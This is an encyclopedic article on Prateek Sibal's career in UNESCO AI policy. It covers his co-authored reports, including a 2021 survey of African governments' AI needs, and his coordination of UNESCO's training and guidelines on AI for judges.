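# Prateek Sibal: career and work on AI policy at UNESCO

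## Education, earlier work and posts at UNESCO

Prateek Sibal is a programme specialist in UNESCO's Communication and Information Sector, where he works on policy for artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital technology. His work centres on capacity building (training and advice) for governments, parliaments and courts. He has also written reports on AI policy with UNESCO colleagues.

Most public information about Sibal's career comes from short speaker biographies on conference organisers' websites. Speakers usually supply these themselves, and few are dated. The fullest is *Prateek Sibal*, on the website of RegHorizon, a Swiss organiser of AI policy conferences.

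### What UNESCO does about AI

UNESCO's more than 190 member states can use it to adopt two main kinds of legal text. Conventions, such as the World Heritage Convention of 1972, bind the states that ratify them. Recommendations are not binding, but governments agree to put them before their own authorities and to report on what they did with them. The member states chose a recommendation for AI. UNESCO can also advise governments that ask for help and train their staff, but it cannot license an AI model, inspect a company or fine anyone.

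The member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. It sets out a few broad values, human rights first among them, and derives ten principles from them, such as proportionality, privacy, transparency and human oversight. A longer part turns these into requests to governments in eleven policy areas, from data and education to health and the environment. For example, states should introduce ethical impact assessments, in which an agency examines an AI system's likely effects on people's rights and monitors them once the system is in use. States should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. They should also strengthen judges' ability to decide cases that involve AI, which is the request closest to Sibal's own work.

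UNESCO helps states follow the Recommendation with a readiness assessment, a structured review of a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. UNESCO and the Indian ministry for electronics and information technology launched the report on India's assessment in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit (UNESCO, 2026). The law firm Ikigai Law carried out the assessment, with the government's IndiaAI Mission as a partner and support from an American foundation. The report's findings and recommendations are not binding on the Indian government.

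Several UNESCO sectors share the work on AI. The Social and Human Sciences Sector managed the drafting of the Recommendation and runs the readiness assessments. The Education Sector advises on AI in schools. Sibal works in the Communication and Information Sector, whose older areas of work are press freedom, the safety of journalists, public access to information and the preservation of documents. It began working on AI through internet policy. His biographies don't mention any part in drafting the Recommendation, and the fact that he works in a different sector is a reason not to assume he had one.

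### Before UNESCO

According to RegHorizon, Sibal previously worked for a member of parliament in India and consulted for the city government of Vancouver, Canada, and for REN21 in Paris. He also founded a multilingual education start-up to publish books in India's tribal languages.

REN21's *Advancing the Global Renewable Energy Transition* (2017) describes REN21 (Renewable Energy Policy Network for the 21st Century) as bringing together governments, non-governmental organisations, research institutions, international organisations and industry to exchange knowledge and speed up the move to renewable energy. Though the subject is far from AI, this method is close to the one UNESCO calls "multistakeholder", in which companies, researchers and civil society take part in making policy alongside governments.

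India's constitution officially recognizes 22 languages, but only two, Santali and Bodo, are spoken mainly by communities that the state classes as tribal. Speakers of the many other tribal languages have little to read in them, and the start-up addressed this gap. It is unclear how many books it published, or in which languages.

His biographies don't mention any degrees, the dates of any of these jobs or the year he joined UNESCO. The order of the jobs is also uncertain, because RegHorizon only lists them.

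### His post at UNESCO

The biographies give the same rank and department for him, but different names for his section and different accounts of how much of UNESCO's AI work is his.

Most of them place him in the Digital Policies and Digital Transformation Section. The earliest dated one is from the 2023 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, where he was listed for the parliamentary track, a set of sessions for legislators. IGF described him as leading the Sector's work on AI and digital transformation, mainly by training and advising ministries, parliaments and courts. The same description appears word for word in IGF's undated *Prateek Sibal* and in RegHorizon's long biography, so the three are copies of one text and not independent evidence.

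Two undated pages instead place him in the Digital Innovation and Transformation Section. They are *Prateek Sibal* from ICEGOV, a conference series on electronic government, and the shorter of RegHorizon's two *Prateek Sibal* pages. Both describe him as "coordinating" work that the IGF text describes him as leading, and neither mentions the three branches of government. According to the ICEGOV page, he coordinates the Communication and Information Sector's work on AI and digital transformation, while the RegHorizon page a­dds internet governance and extends his role to the whole organisation's work.

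The narrower version is more believable because other sectors of UNESCO run large AI programmes of their own, and a programme specialist ranks below both section chiefs and sector heads. Similarly, "leads" probably means that he plans and runs the programmes within a department that others head.

The order of the two section names is harder to determine. Sibal was in Digital Policies and Digital Transformation by the IGF's 2023 meeting and still there in February 2025, so the other name dates from before or after that period. The duties are so similar that it seems more likely the section was renamed than that he changed jobs. If the innovation name is older, the difference in wording might reflect a shift in his job towards training officials and judges, but without dates this is only a guess.

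The École normale supérieure, a university in Paris, lists Sibal with the same post and section on its page *Prateek Sibal*, for a session on trust in AI on 11 February 2025. This is the newest dated page that names his post, so whether he still held it in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

RegHorizon's long biography also contains the largest claim about his results, that the programmes he leads "have supported over 100 countries" in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe, which would be more than half of UNESCO's members. The biography does not list the countries or define support, which could range from a year of advice to one official attending a workshop. The figure describes the reach of UNESCO programmes, which also involve other staff and partners. It is best treated as his own summary until someone publishes a count.

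### Teaching and doctoral study

Alongside his UNESCO post, Sibal teaches a course on digital government at Sciences Po, a Paris university known for political science. The course covers how states use digital technology to run their services and make decisions. Both RegHorizon biographies mention it, and the longer one lists his position as adjunct, meaning part-time.

According to the shorter RegHorizon biography, he is also a PhD scholar at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin. The biography doesn't include his thesis subject or starting year. The other biographies don't mention the doctorate or use the title "Dr" for him. It is unclear whether he has finished the degree.

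### Seats on outside bodies

According to the longer RegHorizon biography, Sibal sits on six international AI policy committees. The biography is undated, but it describes the Council of Europe's committee as "working on the Convention on AI". That committee began work in 2022 and the Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024, so the list probably dates from between those years. He may since have left some of these committees.

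Sibal represents UNESCO at GlobalPolicy.AI, a platform on which eight intergovernmental organisations exchange information about their AI policies. They include the World Bank, the European Commission, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The platform makes no rules. It is useful because a government can get advice on AI from several of these organisations at once, and each has reason to know what the others are telling it.

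RegHorizon lists him as a member of four working groups:

- The OECD's working group on AI. The OECD wrote one of the first sets of AI principles that governments adopted, in 2019, and has since helped states apply them. It has had both a working party of government delegates and networks of invited experts, and the biography does not make clear which of these it means.
- The African Union's working group on AI. The African Union has 55 member states, and the group has helped it prepare a common position on the technology.
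- A group on the "Open AI Definition" at the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which has nothing to do with the company OpenAI. The Alliance keeps a register of software, data and other digital material that anyone may use and adapt. AI systems are awkward to fit into such a register, because a developer can publish the finished model and keep back the data and code that went into it. Any definition has to settle how much of this must be public before the system counts as open.
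- The law and technology group of the World Bank's Global Forum on Law, Justice and Development, a network through which legal institutions share what they know about law in developing countries.

Sibal was an observer at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its committee drafted the first international treaty on AI, which obliges the states that ratify it to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Observers can follow such negotiations and put forward their organisation's views but have no vote. His role shows that UNESCO was represented at the negotiations, but gives little indication of how much he influenced the text.

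### Two documents that credit him

Sibal appears in the acknowledgments of two policy documents from 2024. These give a somewhat better indication of his work than a list of memberships, which doesn't show what a member did.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the better known of the two. The Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July that year. It sets out five aims: to harness the benefits of AI, address its risks, build up capabilities such as electricity, computing power and skills, encourage investment, and foster cooperation. Fifteen action areas follow from these aims. The first is a system of AI governance and regulation at regional and national level, and the second is the use of AI in public services. Others cover media and information literacy, a long-standing concern of Sibal's sector at UNESCO, and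 the adoption of ethical principles. The strategy also calls for the African Union Commission, the Union's executive arm, to produce a five-year implementation plan and hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, and for member states to write national AI strategies.

The acknowledgments list Sibal among those who made "substantive contributions and inputs". He is one of five people listed under UNESCO, which the Commission also thanks for technical support. Eleven others are listed under the African Union's working group on AI, although the biography calls Sibal a member of that group. The likeliest explanation is that the African Union sorted contributors by employer and used the working group's label only for people sent by member states. The document indicates that he contributed to the strategy as a UNESCO official, but it does not credit any passage to him. Officials of the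 African Union coordinated the work.

His part in the other document began earlier. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that commissioned expert work on AI, merged with the OECD in mid-2024. One of its projects dealt with diversity and gender equality. In November 2024, *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, by Hellegren Létourneau, Ricaurte Quijano and Prud’homme, turned the project's main report into instructions for ministries and regulators.

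The guide has eight steps, numbered from zero. An official first maps the groups that a planned AI system may affect, then sets up a committee that includes them, agrees goals with them and works out which rights are at risk. Later steps cover design, changes to the law and monitoring. Fourteen recommendations accompany the steps, and some would need legislation. One would permit the processing of special categories of data, such as ethnicity or health. Privacy law often prohibits using such data, but an auditor may need it to find out whether a system treats one group worse than another. Another recommendation would ease the burden of proof for people who bring discrimination claims. Someone denied a benefit by an algorithm can rarely see how it reached the result, and under ordinary rules of evidence may lose the case for that reason alone.

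Isadora Hellegren Létourneau of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, prepared the guide with contributions from the project's two leaders. Sibal did not write it, but Hellegren Létourneau and colleagues thank him twice, as one of 33 members of the project's advisory group and as one of the 12 people who first proposed the project, together with a UNESCO colleague, Vanessa Dreier. Both times the guide lists him as an "Invited Specialist", while it lists two other UNESCO staff in the advisory group as observers. The guide is not official policy of any government. It was planned before the merger, so neither the Partnership's members nor the OECD's approved the text.

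## Reports on AI policy written with UNESCO colleagues

Sibal shares credit for three UNESCO reports on AI policy, published in 2019, 2021 and 2022. The 2019 study had a chapter on Africa, which he and a colleague followed up with the 2021 survey of African governments. The 2022 handbook builds on another chapter of the study, about involving the public in policy. The survey is the best evidence of his own work because he shares credit for it with only one other person.

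### Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies (2019)

*Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* (2019) is a 197-page UNESCO study ("ICTs" are information and communication technologies). UNESCO launched it at that year's Internet Governance Forum in Berlin, according to Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group. UNESCO also published it in Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

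In a leaflet previewing the study, UNESCO credited the research to Xianhong Hu, Bhanu Neupane, Lucia Flores Echaiz, Sibal and Macarena Rivera Lam, in that order. Hu is a UNESCO specialist in internet policy, and Neupane worked in the same Sector as Sibal. The order isn't alphabetical, so fourth place may mean that Sibal did less of the work than Hu or Neupane. But the credit is joint, and there is no good reason to attribute any one chapter to him.

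The five wanted to know how AI affects people's rights and their access to information, and what governments and others could do about it. Their method was to take a framework that UNESCO already used for the internet and apply it to AI. UNESCO's member states had endorsed this framework, ROAM, at their General Conference in 2015, as UNESCO's *Global Challenges for Information Accessibility* (2026) records. Each letter stands for a principle:

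- R is for rights. People should keep their freedom of expression, their privacy and their protection from discrimination when they go online.
- O is for openness. This covers open data, open research and markets that new firms can enter. For AI it also covers whether anyone can find out how an algorithm reached its result.
- A is for access. A country needs skilled people, data, affordable connections and suitable hardware before it can build AI or make much use of it.
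- M is for multi-stakeholder participation in governing the technology, with engineers and journalists among those taking part.

UNESCO adds an X for issues that cut across all four, which in this study were gender equality and Africa.

The data that developers use to train AI systems shows how the framework works. Large technology firms hold huge amounts of data about their users, which puts start-ups at a disadvantage and is a problem of access. One remedy, which comes under openness, is for governments to publish the data they own or have paid for, so that anyone can train a system on it. But someone who combines several open data sets can sometimes identify people whose names the publisher had removed, which damages privacy, a matter of rights. ROAM reveals this conflict but has no rule for settling it. Hu, Neupane, Sibal and the others left that to the fourth principle, arguing that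 people with different interests and knowledge should work such questions out together.

Many of the findings describe both a benefit and a harm of AI. AI removes posts that incite violence, but it also blocks legitimate ones, and people whose posts are removed lack good ways to appeal. It can help journalists check facts, but it has also helped move advertising from newspapers to internet companies that hold more data.

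UNESCO sorted the recommendations by who would have to act. Governments could regulate monopolies and subsidise hardware, companies could assess the human rights risks of the systems they build, and journalists could investigate abuses. UNESCO called these "options for action" and gave no order of priority, which makes them less useful to a ministry with a small budget. Using them also requires knowing what each country lacks. The leaflet mentioned that many African governments lacked AI policies, but little information existed on what those governments were doing or what they wanted.

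### The survey of African governments (2021)

Sibal and Neupane's *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa*, which UNESCO published in March 2021, was an attempt to fill this gap. They wrote it in the Communication and Information Sector and are the only authors named on the imprint page, which carries the usual notice that the opinions are theirs and not necessarily UNESCO's. Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work, and some twenty colleagues and outside experts, including Hu, commented on it.

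The questionnaire had 34 questions on the country's awareness of AI, its priorities, staff, laws and partnerships. To write it, the two drew on the 2019 study and on a UNESCO forum on AI in Africa held in Morocco in 2018. A UNESCO task team of more than 60 specialists reviewed the draft. UNESCO put the survey online in English and French on 5 March 2020. It went to the National Commissions, which link each member state's government to UNESCO and were to pass it on to the officials responsible for AI.

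Respondents initially had a month to reply, but after the COVID-19 pandemic broke out, UNESCO extended the deadline to 30 June while its field offices followed up with respondents. It received 121 responses, of which only 48 were complete. These represented 32 of the continent's 54 countries.

Twenty-six countries reported a serious shortage of people able to deal with the ethics of AI. Nineteen had neither legal frameworks for AI nor enough staff to handle its legal effects. Twenty-two had laws on personal data, but only nine reported any legal protection against biased algorithms. No country had both the data to train AI systems and enough people to develop more.

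The questions most important to Sibal's later work were about the three branches of government. Sibal and Neupane asked whether each branch had taken any steps to train its own people on AI, and what help it needed. The table gives the number of countries, out of 32.

| Branch | Had taken steps | Wanted exchange of knowledge | Wanted training | Wanted help with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 5 | 22 | 25 | 22 |
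| Parliament | 1 | 24 | 29 | 24 |
| Courts | 2 | 25 | 29 | 23 |

Training was the most common request for every branch of government, and the gap between what countries had done and what they wanted was widest for parliaments and courts.

In another question, countries sorted 13 issues by importance and urgency. Twenty-three rated data protection both urgent and important, and 22 gave that rating to using AI for economic growth. Only 12 gave it to the ethics of AI, and seven to measures against biased decisions. UNESCO was drafting its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI at the time, so its priorities differed somewhat from those of the governments it was surveying.

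### How far to trust the numbers

Sibal and Neupane acknowledge that respondents came from many kinds of institution and may not all have known enough to answer every question, and that the results leave out countries that didn't reply. The list of respondents makes both problems look more serious.

The only reply from Benin, Comoros, Eswatini and Rwanda came from a university in each country, and in Eswatini from the university's journalism department. Angola and Senegal answered through their education ministries, and Cabo Verde through its finance ministry. Where a country sent several replies, the two authors sensibly used the one from the ministry in charge of digital technology, but most countries sent only one.

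Who answered for each country matters most where the numbers are smallest. Only Equatorial Guinea reported training its parliament, and its respondent was the ministry for culture, tourism and the arts. Only Equatorial Guinea and Rwanda reported training judges, and Rwanda's respondent was a private university. Neither respondent is an obvious authority on what legislators or judges have learned. The true figures could be zero, or they could be higher than reported, since an education ministry elsewhere might easily not know about a seminar at the supreme court. The data can support little more than the claim that very few countries have trained either group.

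The requests have a similar weakness, because no parliament or court is on the list of respondents. The 29 requests for training judges came from ministries, universities and other bodies on the judges' behalf. The need may still be real, but it is unclear whether judges themselves wanted the training, and on what topics.

The report's count of national AI strategies is probably too high. It lists thirteen countries as having launched one, but elsewhere in the report three of them (Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe) say they are still working on theirs, which suggests an upper limit of ten.

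The 32 countries are also not a random sample. The survey report lists ten African countries whose AI initiatives the 2019 study discussed, and five of them (Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, South Africa and Tunisia) did not take part in the survey. Because several of the more active countries are missing, the results may understate how prepared the continent was.

The survey's design also has a conflict of interest, because UNESCO asked governments what they needed and offers much of what was on the list. UNESCO sent the questionnaire through National Commissions, whose job is to work with UNESCO, and in three countries (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho and Sierra Leone) the commission supplied the only answers. All 32 countries asked UNESCO for help in building skills and institutions. Because the help was free, their agreement is little evidence of how badly each one wanted it.

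Still, respondents did not tick every box: only 21 wanted UNESCO's help with setting standards, and 17 with gender equality. Equatorial Guinea and Rwanda, the two countries that said they had trained their judges, were among the three that did not request training for judges, which suggests that respondents answered carefully. The order of the requests is therefore better evidence than their number. Training was requested more often than policy advice for every branch, and nothing in the survey's design obviously favoured that result, as UNESCO offers both.

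### What the survey recommended, and what has changed since

Sibal and Neupane address their recommendations to international organisations, development agencies and governments. For judges, they propose training modules on the legal questions that AI raises and on how courts and police use it. The modules would cover freedom of expression, access to information, privacy, non-discrimination and gender bias in AI systems. For parliamentarians, they suggest briefings to the committees that deal with new technology, and forums where members can learn from one another. They recommend that ministries add AI and human rights to existing training for officials, which would be cheaper than starting new courses.

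UNESCO was already developing a course on AI for judges when the survey came out, and the survey gave it a reason to expand such work.

Other proposals go beyond training. Countries could form regional working groups on AI with the African Union and set up national help desks to advise officials at short notice. Experts could draft model data protection laws for governments to adapt. Sibal and Neupane give no costs for these proposals and rarely say which organisation should do what, so it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for carrying them out.

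The answers are now more than six years old and out of date as a description of written policy. The African Union adopted its continental strategy in 2024. Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in 2023, and Kenya published a strategy in 2025. It is harder to establish whether parliaments and courts have caught up, because judges' training is not publicly documented the way a strategy is. A fair comparison would require putting the same questions to the parliaments and courts themselves.

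Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Releases New Guide to Help Lawmakers Worldwide, Navigate AI Regulation* describes a UNESCO brief that sorts AI regulation into nine approaches, from broad principles to rules on who pays when a system causes harm. It is unclear whether Sibal worked on the brief.

### Ten building blocks for inclusive policy (2022)

*Multistakeholder AI Development* (Riezebos, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) offers ministries and parliaments a method for deciding whom to involve in writing an AI policy. UNESCO published the guide with the Innovation for Policy Foundation (i4Policy), which has helped run public consultations in more than a dozen African countries. Sibal is fifth of seven "contributing authors", and two other people did additional research. The credit shows that he contributed to the text but not how much, so the guide is weaker evidence of his own views than the survey.

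In the guide, Riezebos and colleagues base their argument for wide participation on the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody knows its effects well enough to regulate it properly. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms depend on it and it is hard to change. They argue that governments will make fewer mistakes early on if they hear from many kinds of people, who will notice different risks. They also concede that such processes often disappoint. Consultations take time and money, well-funded groups can dominate them, and their link to the final decision is often vague.

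To write the guide, the team held five online workshops, interviewed officials and academics about four countries, and collected more than twenty case studies. It divides policymaking into three phases, with a building block for each main task:

- In the agenda-setting phase, a government informs the public about AI, agrees on definitions, appoints an expert group and announces how the process will run. The block on public awareness cites Sibal and Neupane's survey.
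- In the drafting phase, it consults openly, commits itself to using the comments, keeps the policy flexible and builds it on human rights and data protection.
- In the final phase, it adds an action plan to the strategy and monitors the results.

The fifth block, for example, covers open consultation. A ministry can write the policy jointly with outside groups or, more cheaply, prepare a draft with experts and then ask the public for comments. In either case, the guide leaves each country to decide who counts as represented, such as whether one woman at a meeting can stand for women in general.

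Chile is the main example. In 2019 its government began with a conventional plan, in which experts would write a strategy and the public would comment on it, but it changed the plan at the end of that year. From February 2020, anyone could hold a discussion and send in the results, and over six months more than 1,300 people and organisations held discussions and contributed online. The ministry of science arranged 69 regional meetings with 400 participants, and 6,600 people attended online talks on AI. Experts and officials then wrote a draft, which the ministry opened for comment in December 2020. Chile published the final strategy in October 2021, with 70 short-term actions.

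Riezebos and colleagues report that average agreement with the draft's objectives was above 80%. But the respondents chose to take part, and were probably more interested in AI than most Chileans and perhaps friendlier to it. A better test would be whether the comments changed anything. Under the sixth building block, governments should explain how they used the comments, but the case study identifies no provision that Chile changed because of one. It shows that a government can consult widely on a technical subject, but the claim that this leads to better policy still rests largely on theory.

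### The 2021 workshop

While the guide was being prepared, Sibal chaired a session on the same theme at the 2021 Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Poland. IGF lists him first among the organisers and says the session built on the 2019 study, particularly the multi-stakeholder principle in ROAM. IGF's transcript of the session, *Multi-stakeholder approaches for the Design of AI Policies* (2021), was made from live captions, and IGF warns that it may contain errors.

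He opened by asking the panel when they had felt included or excluded in such discussions, and answered first. A few weeks earlier, he had attended a global meeting on AI where he was one of few people from the Global South. Most of the others were older and had known one another for years. He said he "felt quite excluded", even though he was there for an international organisation. Later he suggested a network of participants from the Global South, which UNESCO could host "not to control but just to facilitate". It is unclear whether anyone acted on the suggestion.

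Eleanor Sarpong of the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for cheaper connections, attended the session in person in Poland, but online participants could not see her for much of the discussion. Sibal apologised and asked her for the "hard truth" about how international organisations consult people. Sarpong replied that they often invite one person to speak for a whole continent, hold their discussions in English and overlook groups that can't afford to travel. Her own organisation pays travel costs for such groups.

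Two of Sibal's other remarks give some idea of his approach. After Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI", he agreed that people should trust the process and those who design the systems, rather than AI. On job losses, he argued that policies should be "humane" and consider people's feelings as well as the statistics. He was chairing, and much of what he said restated the speakers' points, so these comments are better read as views he was willing to endorse in public than as a worked-out position.

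The discussion contributed to the guide, which thanks four of the five invited speakers, including Sarpong, in its acknowledgments. Tim Gelissen of i4Policy presented a provisional list of ten building blocks and said the number might change after the session, but it stayed at ten.

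## Training for judges and public officials

Judicial training is the best-documented part of Sibal's work at UNESCO. It is part of the Global Judges' Initiative, through which UNESCO has taught judges, prosecutors and lawyers about freedom of expression since 2014. The initiative added a programme on AI and the rule of law in 2022, after 29 of the 32 countries in the Africa survey asked for training for their judges. Sibal has coordinated and presented parts of this programme, while outside experts wrote its main texts.

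### Why judges need to understand AI

Courts use AI for their own work, and they also decide cases about AI that other people have used.

Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR to sort appeals. The court hears an appeal only if the case matters to society beyond the two parties, and its staff used to take 44 minutes to check this. VICTOR takes about five seconds, the Brazilian federal judge Isabela Ferrari said at a UNESCO session in December 2021 (transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem*, 2021). Ferrari welcomed the help, since some Brazilian lawsuits last 30 years. But nobody told the parties that VICTOR had handled their appeal, so they couldn't contest what it did. A civil servant had to approve each suggestion, which Ferrari thought a weak safeguard because people tend to trust a machine's answer.

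Cases about AI can come from almost any field of law. At the same session, Benes Aldana, president of the National Judicial College, which trains judges in the United States, mentioned faulty medical diagnoses and accidents with self-driving cars. After such an accident, a court may have to decide whether the owner, the manufacturer or the software developer is liable. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against the Dutch government's use of SyRI, an algorithm meant to detect welfare fraud, according to the news site 150sec.

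Sibal has argued that judges can deal with such cases without waiting for new laws. While moderating a session in Geneva in May 2024, he said that most countries had no law that governed AI directly, but that judges could "leverage international human rights law" against bias and discrimination. The quotation comes from Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024), which has a machine-made transcript with some errors. The Dutch ruling supports his argument, because the court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights when the European Union had no AI law. The argument is weaker in countries whose courts cannot apply treaties directly. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said in 2021 that a treaty usually has to pass into national law before a judge can use it, and that it may lose force in the process.

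In Geneva, Sibal also warned about automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without checking it. He said people trust AI systems the way they trust calculators, although AI output can be wrong. He wanted judges to learn how the technology works and where it fails, to develop a "skeptical mindset". He did not oppose AI in courts, and cited a system in São Paulo that he said had cut the time needed to analyse urgent cases about people's liberty from a couple of hours to about 40 minutes. He gave these figures from memory and invited a colleague to correct them.

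### The first online course (2022)

At the 2021 session, Sibal's colleague Vanessa Dreier introduced him as AI project lead in UNESCO's section on "Digital Transformation and Innovation". This suggests that the section name containing "innovation", which appears in some of his biographies, is the older one.

Sibal said the idea for a course on AI came out of the 2020 Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. He described a four-part plan in which UNESCO would form partnerships with international courts and associations of judges, help national judicial schools train their own teachers, produce courses and toolkits, and set up shared online resources. He added that UNESCO should work with lawyers willing to "take these cases and users to court", because new case law depends on someone bringing a case. He also favoured technical standards alongside legislation, since standards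 are easier to update as the technology changes.

The course opened in 2022 as a MOOC, a free online course open to anyone, and UNESCO offered it in seven languages. Its partners were The Future Society, the National Judicial College and Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre that studies the use of digital technology. The six modules covered how courts were deciding cases about AI and the risks of courts using it themselves. One dealt with algorithmic bias and the digital divide. Tawfik Jelassi, the UNESCO assistant director-general who opened the Geneva session, said close to 6,000 people took part in the first run.

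Sibal's title suggests that he ran the project on UNESCO's side. It is no evidence that he wrote any of the modules.

### The Global Toolkit (2023)

The course led to a textbook for people who teach judges, *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary* (Stankovich, Feldfeber and colleagues, 2023), a draft of about 200 pages issued for trial use. Miriam Stankovich, a digital policy specialist at the Center for Digital Acceleration in the United States, prepared most of it. Three members of DataGénero, an organisation that works on data and gender, wrote the section on bias and gender equality, and the South African professor Vukosi Marivate wrote one on African courts. The European Commission paid for the project. The Toolkit lists Sibal first under "project management and coordination", ahead of two consultants and an intern, so he managed it and is not one of its authors.

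It has four modules:

- The first explains what AI is, why data matters and why some systems are "black boxes", whose workings nobody can fully explain.
- The second covers AI in courts, from searching documents to predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.
- The third deals with ethics, bias, facial recognition and deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or sound.
- The fourth goes through the human rights that AI can affect, such as a fair trial, privacy and freedom of expression, and compares ways of regulating it.

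One case study in the second module covers Colombia's Constitutional Court, which has nine judges and receives more than 2,000 requests for protection of rights a day. In 2019 the court announced a trial of Prometea, an Argentine system that drafts documents and suggests outcomes based on earlier cases. Academics and civil society groups objected that nobody could see how Prometea reached its suggestions and that outside developers might see confidential files. The court put the trial on hold and in 2020 released a different system, PretorIA, which sorts cases by topic in a way that people can trace and explain.

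The Toolkit also has exercises, including one in which trainees act as the judge in an invented case, *Smith v. AI Financial Services*. John Smith, an African American, sues a lender whose automated system refused him a mortgage. He has data showing that the system turns down African Americans disproportionately often. The lender replies that its system doesn't consider race and that differences in financial history explain the gap. Smith's expert testifies that the training data was racially biased. The lender's expert answers that any bias was unintentional and that the lender tested the system carefully.

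A system can discriminate without being given an applicant's race, which weakens the lender's reply. If the system learns from unfair past decisions, it may pick up details that correlate with race, such as a home address, and repeat the pattern. Trainees have to separate intent from effect, because some countries' laws forbid practices that disproportionately harm one group even if nobody intended the harm. They also consider whether the lender told applicants about the AI and tried to reduce the bias. In the Toolkit's version, Smith wins compensation and the court orders the lender to revise the system.

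The exercise teaches the main legal distinction well, but it prints the outcome directly below the facts, even though trainees are supposed to decide the case under their own country's law. It also leaves out approval rates and credit histories, so trainees can't test the lender's main defence. Judges in a real trial would spend much of their time on that evidence.

### The survey of judicial operators

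In late 2023 UNESCO surveyed judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff about how they used AI. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, helped design and run the survey and presented it at the Geneva session. Sibal's documented role was moderating that session.

The later *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (Gutiérrez, 2024) reports the main results: 93% of respondents were familiar with AI, 44% used tools such as ChatGPT for work, and 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. Most respondents called themselves only moderately familiar with AI, and the 44% includes people who had used a chatbot for work only occasionally.

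Gutiérrez's other results from Geneva show why the lack of guidance matters. Among those who used AI tools, 71% relied on free versions and only 16% had access through their organisation. A judge who pastes a case file into a free chatbot may be giving confidential details to a private company. The most common use was searching for laws and earlier judgments, which is risky because chatbots sometimes invent them. 150sec reports that lawyers in two English cases submitted fictitious judgments in this way, and that a senior judge warned in June 2025 that doing so could lead to criminal sanctions.

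The survey sampled over 500 people in 96 countries, according to *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, a notice of the Geneva session from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. That is about five people per country, too few to describe any one judiciary. It is unclear how UNESCO recruited them. If it recruited through its own network of former trainees, the respondents were probably more interested in technology than most judges, and the 44% would be too high for judges in general. Diaz-Morales (2025), in *AI and Gender in the Judicial System*, also criticises the survey for not comparing women's and men's use of AI.

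*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports a later survey with a better design, which drew a random sample of US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. The two surveys' percentages don't show a trend, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

### Guidelines for courts and tribunals

About 90% of respondents wanted UNESCO to issue guidelines. Gutiérrez wrote the first draft, and 20 other experts, including Stankovich and judges from Senegal and Spain, commented on it or attended workshops. Sibal is not on the list of contributors. UNESCO invited public comments on the third draft until 5 September 2024.

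The draft has thirteen principles, followed by separate advice for institutions and for individual judges. The first principle, human rights, covers fairness, non-discrimination, fair procedure and personal data. Under other principles, courts should understand a system's limits before using it, tell people when AI affects a decision about them, and keep records that an auditor can check. The human oversight principle is that courts should not rely exclusively on AI for decisions that may harm someone's rights. Under the responsibility principle, a judge who uses AI is accountable for the result, although the supplier may also be liable if the system is defective.

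The advice for institutions begins with impact assessments, which the 2021 Recommendation also calls for. A court should carry one out before it introduces a system that supports decisions, and should make the assessment available for public comment. Under this advice, Brazil's Supreme Court would have had to consider, before introducing VICTOR, whether to tell the parties about it.

UNESCO planned to publish the final text in November 2024 but took a year longer. The guidelines were still a draft in December 2024, when Sibal was online moderator for a session on them, as the Internet Governance Forum's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024) shows. UNESCO officially launched them in London on 4 December 2025, and the number of principles had grown to fifteen, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025).

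It is hard to tell how much of the substance changed. The draft already covered every area listed in Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025), including transparency, accountability and human oversight. The two extra principles may be new ideas, or UNESCO may have split up the first one, which already had four parts. *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, by the Argentine law firm Marval, reports one difference that could matter in practice. It says the final text opposes letting automated systems decisively influence judgments, while the draft only opposed relying on them exclusively. The stricter wording is also harder to enforce, since judges affected by automation bias may not notice how much a suggestion influenced them.

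#### Objections and replies

The sharpest criticism came from Caitlin Kraft-Buchman, who runs an alliance for inclusive algorithms, at the Geneva session, while UNESCO was still preparing the guidelines. She was disturbed that people in the justice system would adopt generative AI before they understood its biases. She cited research on racial bias that had become less visible in newer models but had not gone away. She predicted that within six to nine months people would take generative AI "off the table" until they had fixed it. Stankovich replied that judges were already using AI, so they needed simple, practical tools such as human rights impact assessments.

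Courts have continued to use generative AI, which supports Stankovich's view of what judges would do but doesn't resolve Kraft-Buchman's worry about bias. Guidelines can't remove bias from a model that a court buys, but they can give the court reasons to refuse it. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes a position between the two, arguing that courts should first examine AI's possible harms and ask whether another solution would be less risky. For example, a court with a backlog might need more judges.

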